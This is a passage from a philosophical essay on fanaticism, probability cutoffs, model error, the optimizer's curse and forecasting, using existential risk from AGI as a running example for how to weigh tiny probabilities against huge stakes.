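The Indus Valley objection assumes that if A would not be better than B whatever you learned, then A is not better than B now. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics violate this principle too, because fanaticism makes it possible to construct a gamble that is better than every one of its possible results. For someone who maximises expected value, one such gamble is to toss a coin until it lands heads and create 2 happy people if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if three, and so on. The expected number of people is infinite, even though every possible result is finite.

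If two gambles of this kind, X and Y, are independent and Y's prizes are slightly larger, then Y is better than X. But Y's result will be finite, and therefore worse than an unplayed X. Whatever the result, you would conclude on learning it that Y was no better than X, even though Y is better before you learn the result. Opponents of fanaticism can therefore make the same complaint against fanatics that Wilkinson makes against them, and the Indus Valley example gives no reason to prefer either side.

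Russell also criticises an argument by Beckstead and Thomas about distant galaxies. Suppose that, whatever we do, n people will exist in another galaxy with probability p. One action here would create N people in exactly the cases where those n exist. Another would create n people in a different set of cases, with probability q. If N is a trillion times n and p is a trillion times q, the first action is obviously better. But if we count the other galaxy, the first action gives a p chance of n + N people, and the second gives a p + q chance of n people. The first therefore offers a vastly larger prize at a very slightly lower probability. In some such case, a timid theory implies that the first is not better, so its ranking of the two actions depends on people whom nobody here can affect.

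The general principle behind this argument is that adding the same distant events to both options never changes their ranking. Russell derives a contradiction from it, using the coin lottery above. Call that lottery W, and now let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities as W but one fewer person created in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than either. If the principle is true, W here and W in another galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there.

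Russell then links the lotteries with one extra toss. If it lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. If it lands tails, the numbers are swapped. Both lotteries still have the right probabilities, but together they always create twice W's number, which is what two copies of W create. So two copies of W would have to be better than themselves.

This contradiction arises only with infinitely many possible results, and the galaxy argument needs just a few. One could save the galaxy argument by limiting the principle to simple gambles, but Russell sees no reason to believe the limited principle that would not also support the general one. Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange, not that fanaticism is false. The contradiction does not affect the argument from scale independence, which seems to be the strongest argument for fanaticism. But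 someone who thinks that value counts for less as it accumulates will deny that saving a million people counts a million times as much as saving one.

### Small changes in a middling risk

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices about extinction hardly ever resemble the one critics of fanaticism usually imagine, between a certain good and a tiny chance of a huge one. Typically, humanity faces some middling risk, say 10%, whether or not you act, and your action changes it slightly. People who would refuse to sacrifice a thousand lives for a 1 in 10¹² chance of saving humanity would presumably also refuse to sacrifice them to cut the risk from 10% to 9.9999999999%.

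But a rule that forbids all such trades can leave someone who follows it worse off for certain. Suppose a player is about to spin a wheel with 1,000 equally likely numbers, each of which pays 1,001 happy years. The first trade adds a year to every number and takes 1,001 years off number 1. The next adds a year to every number and takes 1,001 off number 2, and so on. A player who thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss is too small to outweigh an almost certain gain will accept every trade. After 1,000 trades, each number has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001, so the player has gone from a certain 1,001 years to a certain 1,000.

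The same problem arises with any threshold, though a lower one requires more trades. Someone who ignores changes smaller than 1 in 10¹⁵ would have to make at least 10¹⁵ trades, so nobody is likely to lose money this way. Tarsney still considers this too serious a flaw to accept, and advises critics to adopt permissivism, the weaker position that fanatical choices are rationally permitted but not required. A person can decline to rank the long shot against the sure thing, and may then choose either.

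### An upper limit on utility

The most common way to avoid fanaticism is to maximise expected utility instead of expected value. Utility measures how much an outcome counts in a decision. If it has an upper limit, some probabilities are so small that no prize, however large, is worth as much at those odds as a good one can have for certain. An upper limit is easiest to accept for the length of one person's life, since the trillionth year might well add little to the ones before it. It is harder to accept for the number of other people saved, because a person is no less worth saving when someone else has already saved a billion others.

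A limit on value also leads to odd choices even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, so the first gamble ranks higher.

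It does not even reliably rule out long shots about extinction. Tarsney explains why: if humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world is already close to the limit, and an ordinary benefit adds almost nothing to it. Take an invented utility function,

utility = N/(N + 1 trillion),

where N is the number of lives lived from now on. Utility is near zero if humanity soon dies out, and can never exceed one. If survival would bring 10¹⁶ lives, another 1,000 lives raise utility by about 1 in 10¹⁷. A 1 in 10¹² chance of averting extinction is worth about 1 in 10¹², which is 100,000 times as much.

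The result changes if there is a 10% risk of extinction that the action barely affects. In a world where extinction is about to happen, 1,000 extra lives raise utility by about 1 in 10⁹. Multiplied by the 10% risk, that is 1 in 10¹⁰, a hundred times the value of the long shot. So under the theory, the long shot is better when extinction is very unlikely and the 1,000 lives are better when it is fairly likely, which is not what most people who want a limit intend.

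People who think utility is only probably limited have a further problem. Some philosophers believe we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and weigh moral theories by their probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who does this with expected utility, and gives some credence to a fanatical theory, must be fanatical too, because a weighted sum that includes one unlimited utility function is itself unlimited, however small the weight. They note that one can treat this as an objection to weighing moral theories this way.

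### Ignoring small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. It goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended recent versions. As Wilkinson presents it, Monton's argument is that we live only once, so although maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, nobody lives long enough for a 1 in 10¹² chance to come up. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose long shots do work out on average. This is a good answer for medical research but a weaker one for extinction, which can happen only once and leaves nobody to make up the loss.

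Smith argues that people with limited time and brainpower cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for them must tolerate small errors. We may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so we should also be free to ignore outcomes very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs some tolerance as well. If we may ignore anything below a small probability ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. (Smith's preferred version doesn't exclude fanaticism in any case. When a gamble has finitely many outcomes, it sets the cutoff below the least likely of them.)

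A cutoff also makes decisions depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore probabilities below 1 in a million, and the risk of extinction from AGI is 1 in 100,000. We would count that risk. But if we divide it into 100 equally likely ways for AGI to kill everyone, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and we ignore them all. We can split good outcomes the same way. With a fine enough description, every possible future falls below the cutoff, including the one that will happen.

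Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to a total probability of, say, 1 in a million, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome no longer makes a difference, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking. But a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the cutoff is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

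Tail discounting also doesn't block the choices that Tarsney describes. If the risk of extinction is 10%, extinction is not an extreme outcome with negligible probability, so a cut of 1 in 10¹² in that risk counts in full. Tarsney constructs another version that would block these choices. It compares two options percentile by percentile and ignores any advantage that covers only a tiny range of percentiles. But someone who follows this version will accept all the trades on a wheel with enough numbers, and will certainly end up worse off.

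### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from a rule that almost nobody disputes, which is that we should not choose an option if another option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Tarsney proposes that this is the only rule we need, so we may choose any option that isn't dominated.

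On its own, the rule permits far too much. It does not even require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving 10, because the second option gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one person. But Tarsney found that the rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world and are unsure how much already exists.

Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death, compared with doing nothing. For any total value t, the gamble lifts the world from below t to at least t if the existing total falls short of t by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It drops the world below t if the existing total exceeds t by less than one life and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which success matters is twice as wide, so the gamble improves the chance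 of reaching t unless the probability of the existing totals falls off very steeply. If this is true for every t, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Very little uncertainty about the existing total is enough to make the rule agree almost exactly with expected value in ordinary cases. In Tarsney's example, a person is 95% sure that the existing total lies within a range of 1,000 lives, and considers a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

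Long shots need much more uncertainty about the existing total. Compare saving v lives for certain with a chance p of a huge prize. The long shot raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most p. Saving v lives raises it by the probability that the existing total falls short by v or less. For the long shot to dominate, the existing total can have no more than roughly a probability p of falling within any range v lives wide, so the uncertainty must spread over at least v/p lives. If v is 1,000, that is 100,000 lives for a 1 in 100 chance, and 10¹⁵ lives for a 1 in 10¹² chance.

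Anyone who wonders whether other planets have inhabitants is uncertain about the number of lives in the universe by more than 100,000. It is less clear whether reasonable people should be uncertain by 10¹⁵ lives. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney expects dominance to favour many long shots with chances as low as 1 in 10⁹, and probably much lower. This leaves open whether it favours long shots with a chance of 1 in 10¹².

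This theory explains why we should take ordinary good bets and may refuse absurd ones, without any arbitrary cutoff. But it also implies that our duties depend on how much we know about other planets, which is close to what Wilkinson found absurd about Egypt. And where neither option dominates, the theory doesn't rank either above the other. Russell calls its rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because refusing an absurd gamble is no better than accepting it.

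### A tool that breaks

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) rejects the demand for a complete theory. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity successfully, although nobody has combined them, and they do not apply both to every problem. Decision theory may likewise be useful for ordinary choices but not for those the devil offers. Schwitzgebel thinks we can reasonably disregard decision theory's results below some vague level of improbability, and refuses on principle to specify that level.

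Chappell objected in a comment that informality does not help, because anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be fanatical, timid or non-transitive, with or without a formula. If there is no right response, Chappell argued, rationality itself has broken down, and it is misleading to blame the formalism. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit in advance to an answer about 10⁵⁰⁰ years of life, which we can barely conceive. That is a fair reply about the devil's tickets, but it gives little help to a donor with a 1 in 10¹² chance of preventing extinction, since nobody knows whether the formalism still works at such odds.

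### Two chances of averting extinction

To compare the theories, suppose that humanity's future would hold 10¹⁶ lives, and that a sum of money could either save 1,000 people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction. A 1 in 100 chance of averting extinction means lowering the risk from 10% to 9%. A 1 in 10¹² chance could mean lowering a 10% risk by 1 in 10¹², or eliminating a risk of 1 in 10¹². In expectation, the larger chance saves 10¹⁴ lives and the smaller one saves 10,000. The cutoffs in the table are all 1 in a million, and the utility limit is the invented one above.

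| Theory | Risk falls from 10% to 9% | 10% risk falls by 1 in 10¹² | Risk of 1 in 10¹² disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Expected utility with a limit | Reduce the risk | Save the 1,000 | Reduce the risk |
| Ignoring improbable outcomes | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk, unless the cutoff applies to the money's chance of mattering | Save the 1,000 |
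| Tail discounting | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Save the 1,000 |
| Comparing percentiles | Reduce the risk | Save the 1,000 | Save the 1,000 |
| Stochastic dominance | Reduce the risk | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Permissivism | Reduce the risk, unless 1 in 100 counts as tiny | Either | Either |
| Schwitzgebel's view | Reduce the risk | No fixed answer | No fixed answer |

Theories that reject transitivity are omitted because they have no implication here until someone specifies which comparisons fail. The rest have the same implication for the 1 in 100 chance, with one reservation, so a government that could lower the risk by a percentage point would not have to settle any of these disputes.

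The argument from stakes never depends on fanaticism if only living people count. With 8 billion lives at stake, a chance below 1 in 8 billion is worth less in expectation than saving one person for certain, so the extreme cases fail on expected value alone. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions, which they think would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, is far above that limit. The hypothetical researcher's 1 in 100 million chance of making a difference is closer to the limit but still above it, so that career is defensible without fanaticism. A cutoff of 1 in a million would rule the career out, however, if applied to each person's contribution instead of to AI safety work as a whole.

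When future lives count, much smaller probabilities can matter. Tarsney quotes a 2013 passage in which Bostrom gives a 1% chance to a future of 10⁵² lives and considers lowering existential risk by 1 in 10²⁰. On those numbers, the reduction is worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation, so it would be better than saving everyone now alive from certain death. Even accepting this conclusion does not strictly require fanaticism, because someone with a high enough limit on utility or a low enough probability cutoff could act on a chance of 1 in 10²⁰ and still refuse to act on one of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

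Advocates rely on fanaticism when they use the size of the future to answer every doubt about the probabilities. If a critic objects that the chance of making a difference is a million times smaller than advocates claim, they can reply that the future is large enough to make up for it. If they would give the same reply for every further factor of a million, they are assuming that no probability is too small to act on if enough is at stake. An advocate who defends a particular estimate with evidence, and would give up the argument if the estimate turned out to be far too high, assumes much less.

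## Why estimates become less reliable as stakes grow

An advocate who relies on a particular estimate, rather than on the size of the future, needs that estimate to be roughly right. If an estimate of how much a programme lowers the probability of extinction is off by one in a million, the error amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation when 8 billion lives are at stake, and 10 billion when 10¹⁶ are. Statistical theory supports the overconfidence objection in some cases, but in others the same uncertainty makes a danger more worrying.

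### Errors in the argument itself

Whoever calculates a risk assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, an early version of the paper on which Chappell relies, correct for this with a formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the statement that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only P(X|A). The reader has to estimate the chance that the argument is unsound and the probability of X in that case.

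Errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1954, physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

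The paper's main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States would create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

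Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%. Suppose also that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 if the argument was wrong. The second half of the formula then gives

0.001 × 0.003 = 0.000003, or 3 in a million,

which is 1,500 times the physicists' figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate that number properly.

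The original argument did contain a mistake, although its conclusion was apparently true. After RHIC had run for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and concluded that the risk was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Its safety report gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Any black holes small enough for the collider to make should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones here without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, those that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed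 dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because independent arguments are unlikely to all be wrong.

*Probing the Improbable* (2010) argues that the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider was insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the report was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and the paper found no argument that it was. This standard seems too demanding, because a flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger. But the paper is right that the physicists' own numbers can't settle the matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the safety report's writers spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there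 were a one in a billion chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the risk from that possibility would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. AGI is different because many researchers have described ways it could escape control.

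The same formula also lowers very high estimates of risk. Suppose an argument implies a 99.9% chance that AGI would kill everyone, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 50% if it is. The overall risk is then about 95%. The chance of survival rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20, which is a large change for anyone deciding whether safety work is hopeless.

However, doubting an argument doesn't make a moderate risk negligible unless the doubt is extreme. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, P(X) is at least P(X|A) × P(A). Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of extinction. Anyone who gives it a 1 in 100 chance of being sound must accept a risk of at least 1 in 1,000. To put the risk as low as one in a million, they would have to be at least 99.999% sure that the argument is wrong.

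### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option that looks best out of many is another source of error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who do this should expect disappointment, even if nobody has exaggerated anything.

Suppose a foundation compares three projects that would each save no lives. Its estimates are correct on average but have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 100 lives. On average, the project that looks best will appear to save 85 lives. With four projects the figure is 103, and with ten it is 154. The more projects the foundation examines, the more likely it is to greatly overestimate one and then choose it.

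Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the option's true value, and usually higher. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, which is correct on average. The truly best option is in turn worth at least as much as the chosen one.

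The curse is weaker if the options really do differ a lot, because mistakes then rarely change their order. It is also weaker if the estimates share the same errors, as when every project depends on one forecast of when AGI will arrive. (The original paper's numbers for options of different value were themselves wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) blames an error in the simulation, which left the general pattern intact.)

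The optimizer's curse matters most when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones that were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that the same might happen when donors compare AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor.

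titotal also applied the idea to dangers in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The simulated researcher examines 100 threats, most of them very improbable, and typically misjudges each one by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the threat that looks worst is about 60,000 times less probable than the researcher believes. With ten threats the factor is about 1,000. Smaller errors help a lot: if the typical error is a factor of ten instead of 100, the exaggeration falls roughly a hundredfold.

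*Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* replies that the model doesn't update on evidence and that titotal claims far more than the model implies. It argues that the model might at most show that estimates for narrow, speculative and unresearched threats are too high. This objection is reasonable, because people have spent years arguing about AI and testing real systems since it was first listed as a danger. Those tests cannot measure the probability of extinction, though, and titotal doubts that debate alone will correct an error of this size. The simulation is a good reason to distrust a ranking of threats, but its figure of 60,000 depends on almost all threats being tiny, an assumption that titotal names as the most likely weak point.

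### Shrinking an estimate towards experience

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one believed before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky argued for this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded.

One of Karnofsky's examples is a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews, all five stars, and the other has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. The website BeerAdvocate deals with such cases by giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

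For charities, Karnofsky uses a prior in the shape of a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance a. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in that estimate has variance b. The best guess is an average of 0 and X in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

adjusted value = (0/a + X/b) ÷ (1/a + 1/b) = X × a/(a + b).

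In titotal's simulation, the true effects of charities have a standard deviation of 100 lives, so a is 10,000. For well-studied charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so b is 2,500 and the formula multiplies each estimate by 0.8. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so b is 40,000 and the multiplier is 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives therefore becomes 200 for a well-studied charity and 50 for a speculative one. This correction removed the curse from the simulation, but titotal warns that nobody knows the right variances for real charities.

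Karnofsky next considers a claim so rough that its error is as large as the claim itself. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of X, then a is 1, b is X², and

adjusted value = X/(1 + X²).

For large X, this value is almost exactly 1/X, so larger claims are worth less. Karnofsky welcomes this result. On this view, if a stranger demands $10, you should take a threat to harm one person more seriously than a threat to harm 100.

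Karnofsky's formula also contradicts a common way of being cautious. Someone might say that a claim of 1 million is 99.99% likely to be worthless, which still leaves an expected value of 100. His formula gives an expected value of one millionth. When Ord mentioned the collider paper in the comments, Karnofsky objected that it used this cautious method. The formula for model error is a basic law of probability, but Karnofsky has a point that people using it often estimate the chance that an argument is sound without considering how extravagant its conclusion is.

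### Heavy tails

Karnofsky's result depends on assuming a normal prior. This prior gives an action only about a 1 in 10²³ chance of being worth more than 10 standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who starts with it has almost ruled out very valuable actions before looking at any evidence. Extreme values are less rare in distributions with heavier tails. In a standard Cauchy distribution, which also has a single peak in the middle, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 32.

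The table applies both priors to claims whose error is as large as the claim.

| Claimed value | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value of a huge claim no longer shrinks to nothing, but it is no higher than that of a fairly large claim. With a somewhat heavier tail, the adjusted value grows with the claim without limit. The difference between the normal and Cauchy priors is even clearer for precise estimates. If the error has a standard deviation of only 1, a claim of 100 is adjusted to 50 with the normal prior and to about 99.98 with the Cauchy prior.

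*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy tails to settle conflicts between a prior and the evidence back to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. When the evidence conflicts sharply with a heavy-tailed prior, the calculation essentially discards the prior, according to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019). *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) describes conditions for the reverse, in which an extreme observation loses all influence and the prior stands. Roughly speaking, a huge claim is probably an error if huge errors are more common than huge true values.

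That seems a good description of the mugger, who can easily add zeros to an offer, but it fits AI safety less clearly. Ord commented that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for the mugger and for the collider, while Karnofsky thought such priors more reasonable than Ord did. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve.) But a log-normal prior does not always produce Karnofsky's striking result. Suppose actions typically differ in value by a factor of ten, estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100, and someone claims that an action is a million times as good as usual, which is six factors of ten. The formula multiplies six by 0.2 and gives 1.2, so the middle of the adjusted range is about 16 times as good as usual. The reduction is severe, but a larger claim would still have counted for more.

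In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Jeffrey Russell continues the story of Pascal and the mugger. Pascal's friend suggests planning ahead for mistakes. In their simplest example, half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell them apart. If he judges a mugger to be more honest, the true chance is on average about half of what he thinks, so he should refuse an offer that looks only 50% better than keeping his wallet but still accept one that looks 100 times better. If he judges the mugger to be less honest, he has probably been too suspicious and should accept even more readily. Allowing for error makes Pascal harder to rob, but it only divides the value of an offer by some finite number, so the mugger can always make up for it by promising more.

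Karnofsky trusted the general objection to rough calculations more than this particular formula. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula's mathematics and later became the head of Anthropic, commented that maximising expected value may be the right goal but a bad method, because people calculate it so poorly. Ord replied to the post that one should adjust the numbers and then maximise. For most decisions about AI, these two positions are much the same in practice, since nobody has data on past AGI programmes from which to calculate the adjustment.

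### Numbers with nothing behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and want governments to ignore probabilities of extinction from AI altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose estimate is used to justify a restriction therefore owes the public an explanation of how they reached it.

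Forecasters usually justify an estimate with a record of similar events, called a reference class. Choosing one always takes judgement, though for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. For a country leaving the euro, forecasters might use failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that kill many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

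A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict AGI by estimating how many computations a human brain performs, but their assumptions are much less certain than the astronomers', and the method doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

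That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show which forecasters are good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the exact probabilities of the events they forecast. Those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%.

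F is better, but showing it takes a very large number of forecasts. F's average advantage per forecast is about 1 in 10,000 under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and about 1 in a million under the Brier score, which depends on the squared error. Luck affects the score on each forecast far more, and its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. To be 95% sure that F will come out ahead, we would need about 10⁸ forecasts from each forecaster under the logarithmic score and about 10¹² under the Brier score.

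These numbers are large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. About 100,000 questions are then enough to tell them apart under either score. If they answer only questions about events with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. That is many more than the tournament's 172 questions, but it is possible in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable". Their better argument is that a forecaster who is right about a thousand rare accidents may still be wrong about AI.

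They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. Forecasting the mean, about 0.34%, gives the best average score, although the middle value is 0.01%. But the mean is also the correct number for an expected value calculation, so it isn't biased for that purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in a comment how they can be confident, if nobody can estimate the risk, that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader also suggested that policies should help if the risk turns out to be high.

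Without a reference class, a theory or a track record, nobody can justify a high estimate of the risk, or a low one such as one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to the burden of proof, but that is a political principle, and people who think companies should have to prove their products are safe will reject it.

A government that leaves AI companies alone has also made a decision, and that decision makes sense only if the risk is below some level, whether or not anyone states that level. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in managing risks, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them.

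### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ignorance about climate change is a reason to fear it more. He reasoned that we have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and that not knowing the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable.

Suppose a catastrophe is an outcome five standard deviations worse than expected. Under a normal distribution, its probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,600. A 10% chance that the standard deviation is half as large would lower the original figure by only a tenth. The formula for model error applies here too, with the normal distribution as the argument that may be unsound.

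Weitzman allowed for every possible spread, which produces a heavy tail. The expected loss is then finite only if large losses become improbable quickly enough. If a loss ten times as large is always twenty times less likely, each tenfold step adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total stays small. If it is only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman also assumed that a little extra consumption becomes immensely valuable to people who have almost nothing left. He combined this assumption with the heavy tail to derive the "dismal theorem", which implies that society should be willing to give up practically everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst possible futures.

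William Nordhaus, another economist, answered that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that treated losses this way would spend almost any amount to remove the slightest chance of ruin from any cause, and no society does. Once we assume a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Weitzman accepted this, but pointed out that the result then depends heavily on where we set the limit.

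If only living people count, the possible loss from AGI is limited, so the theorem gives no reason to pay an unlimited amount to prevent extinction. Weitzman's more modest point, that uncertainty about the spread of outcomes raises the estimated probability of disaster, applies to AGI as well as climate. If all future lives count, the limit is so high that the result again depends on the least known part of the distribution.

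### Why ignorance supports opposite conclusions

When evidence is weak, an estimate depends mostly on what one would have believed without it. Karnofsky doesn't know how much good an action would do, so he falls back on the experience that most actions achieve little. Weitzman's uncertainty is about how bad things could get if nobody acts, and experience so far can't rule out the worst.

In the formula for model error, the final estimate depends partly on the risk someone would assume if the argument were unsound. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk of extinction and has a 20% chance of being sound. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at one in a million ends up with about 2%, while someone who would otherwise put it at 5% ends up with 6%. Neither has made a mistake, so more arithmetic won't resolve their disagreement.

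Weitzman's reasoning also depends on knowing which choice carries the risk of catastrophe. If restricting AI might itself cause a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then both choices carry that risk, and our ignorance is not a reason to prefer either.

For a programme that is unlikely to do harm, though, one can accept both corrections, because they apply to different parts of the calculation. In the invented example, early AGI has a 5% probability, and the research programme is estimated to cut the risk by one hundredth. If a sceptic argues that early AGI would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the programme saves 400 lives in expectation. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall chance that early AGI kills everyone is about 1%, and the programme saves about 40,000 lives. But the one-hundredth cut in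 risk is also a guess. If it deserves the same multiplier as titotal's speculative charities, 0.2, the programme saves about 8,000 lives. That is 20 times the sceptic's figure, but still slightly worse than saving 10,000 people for certain with the same money.

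## How extreme stakes distort judgement

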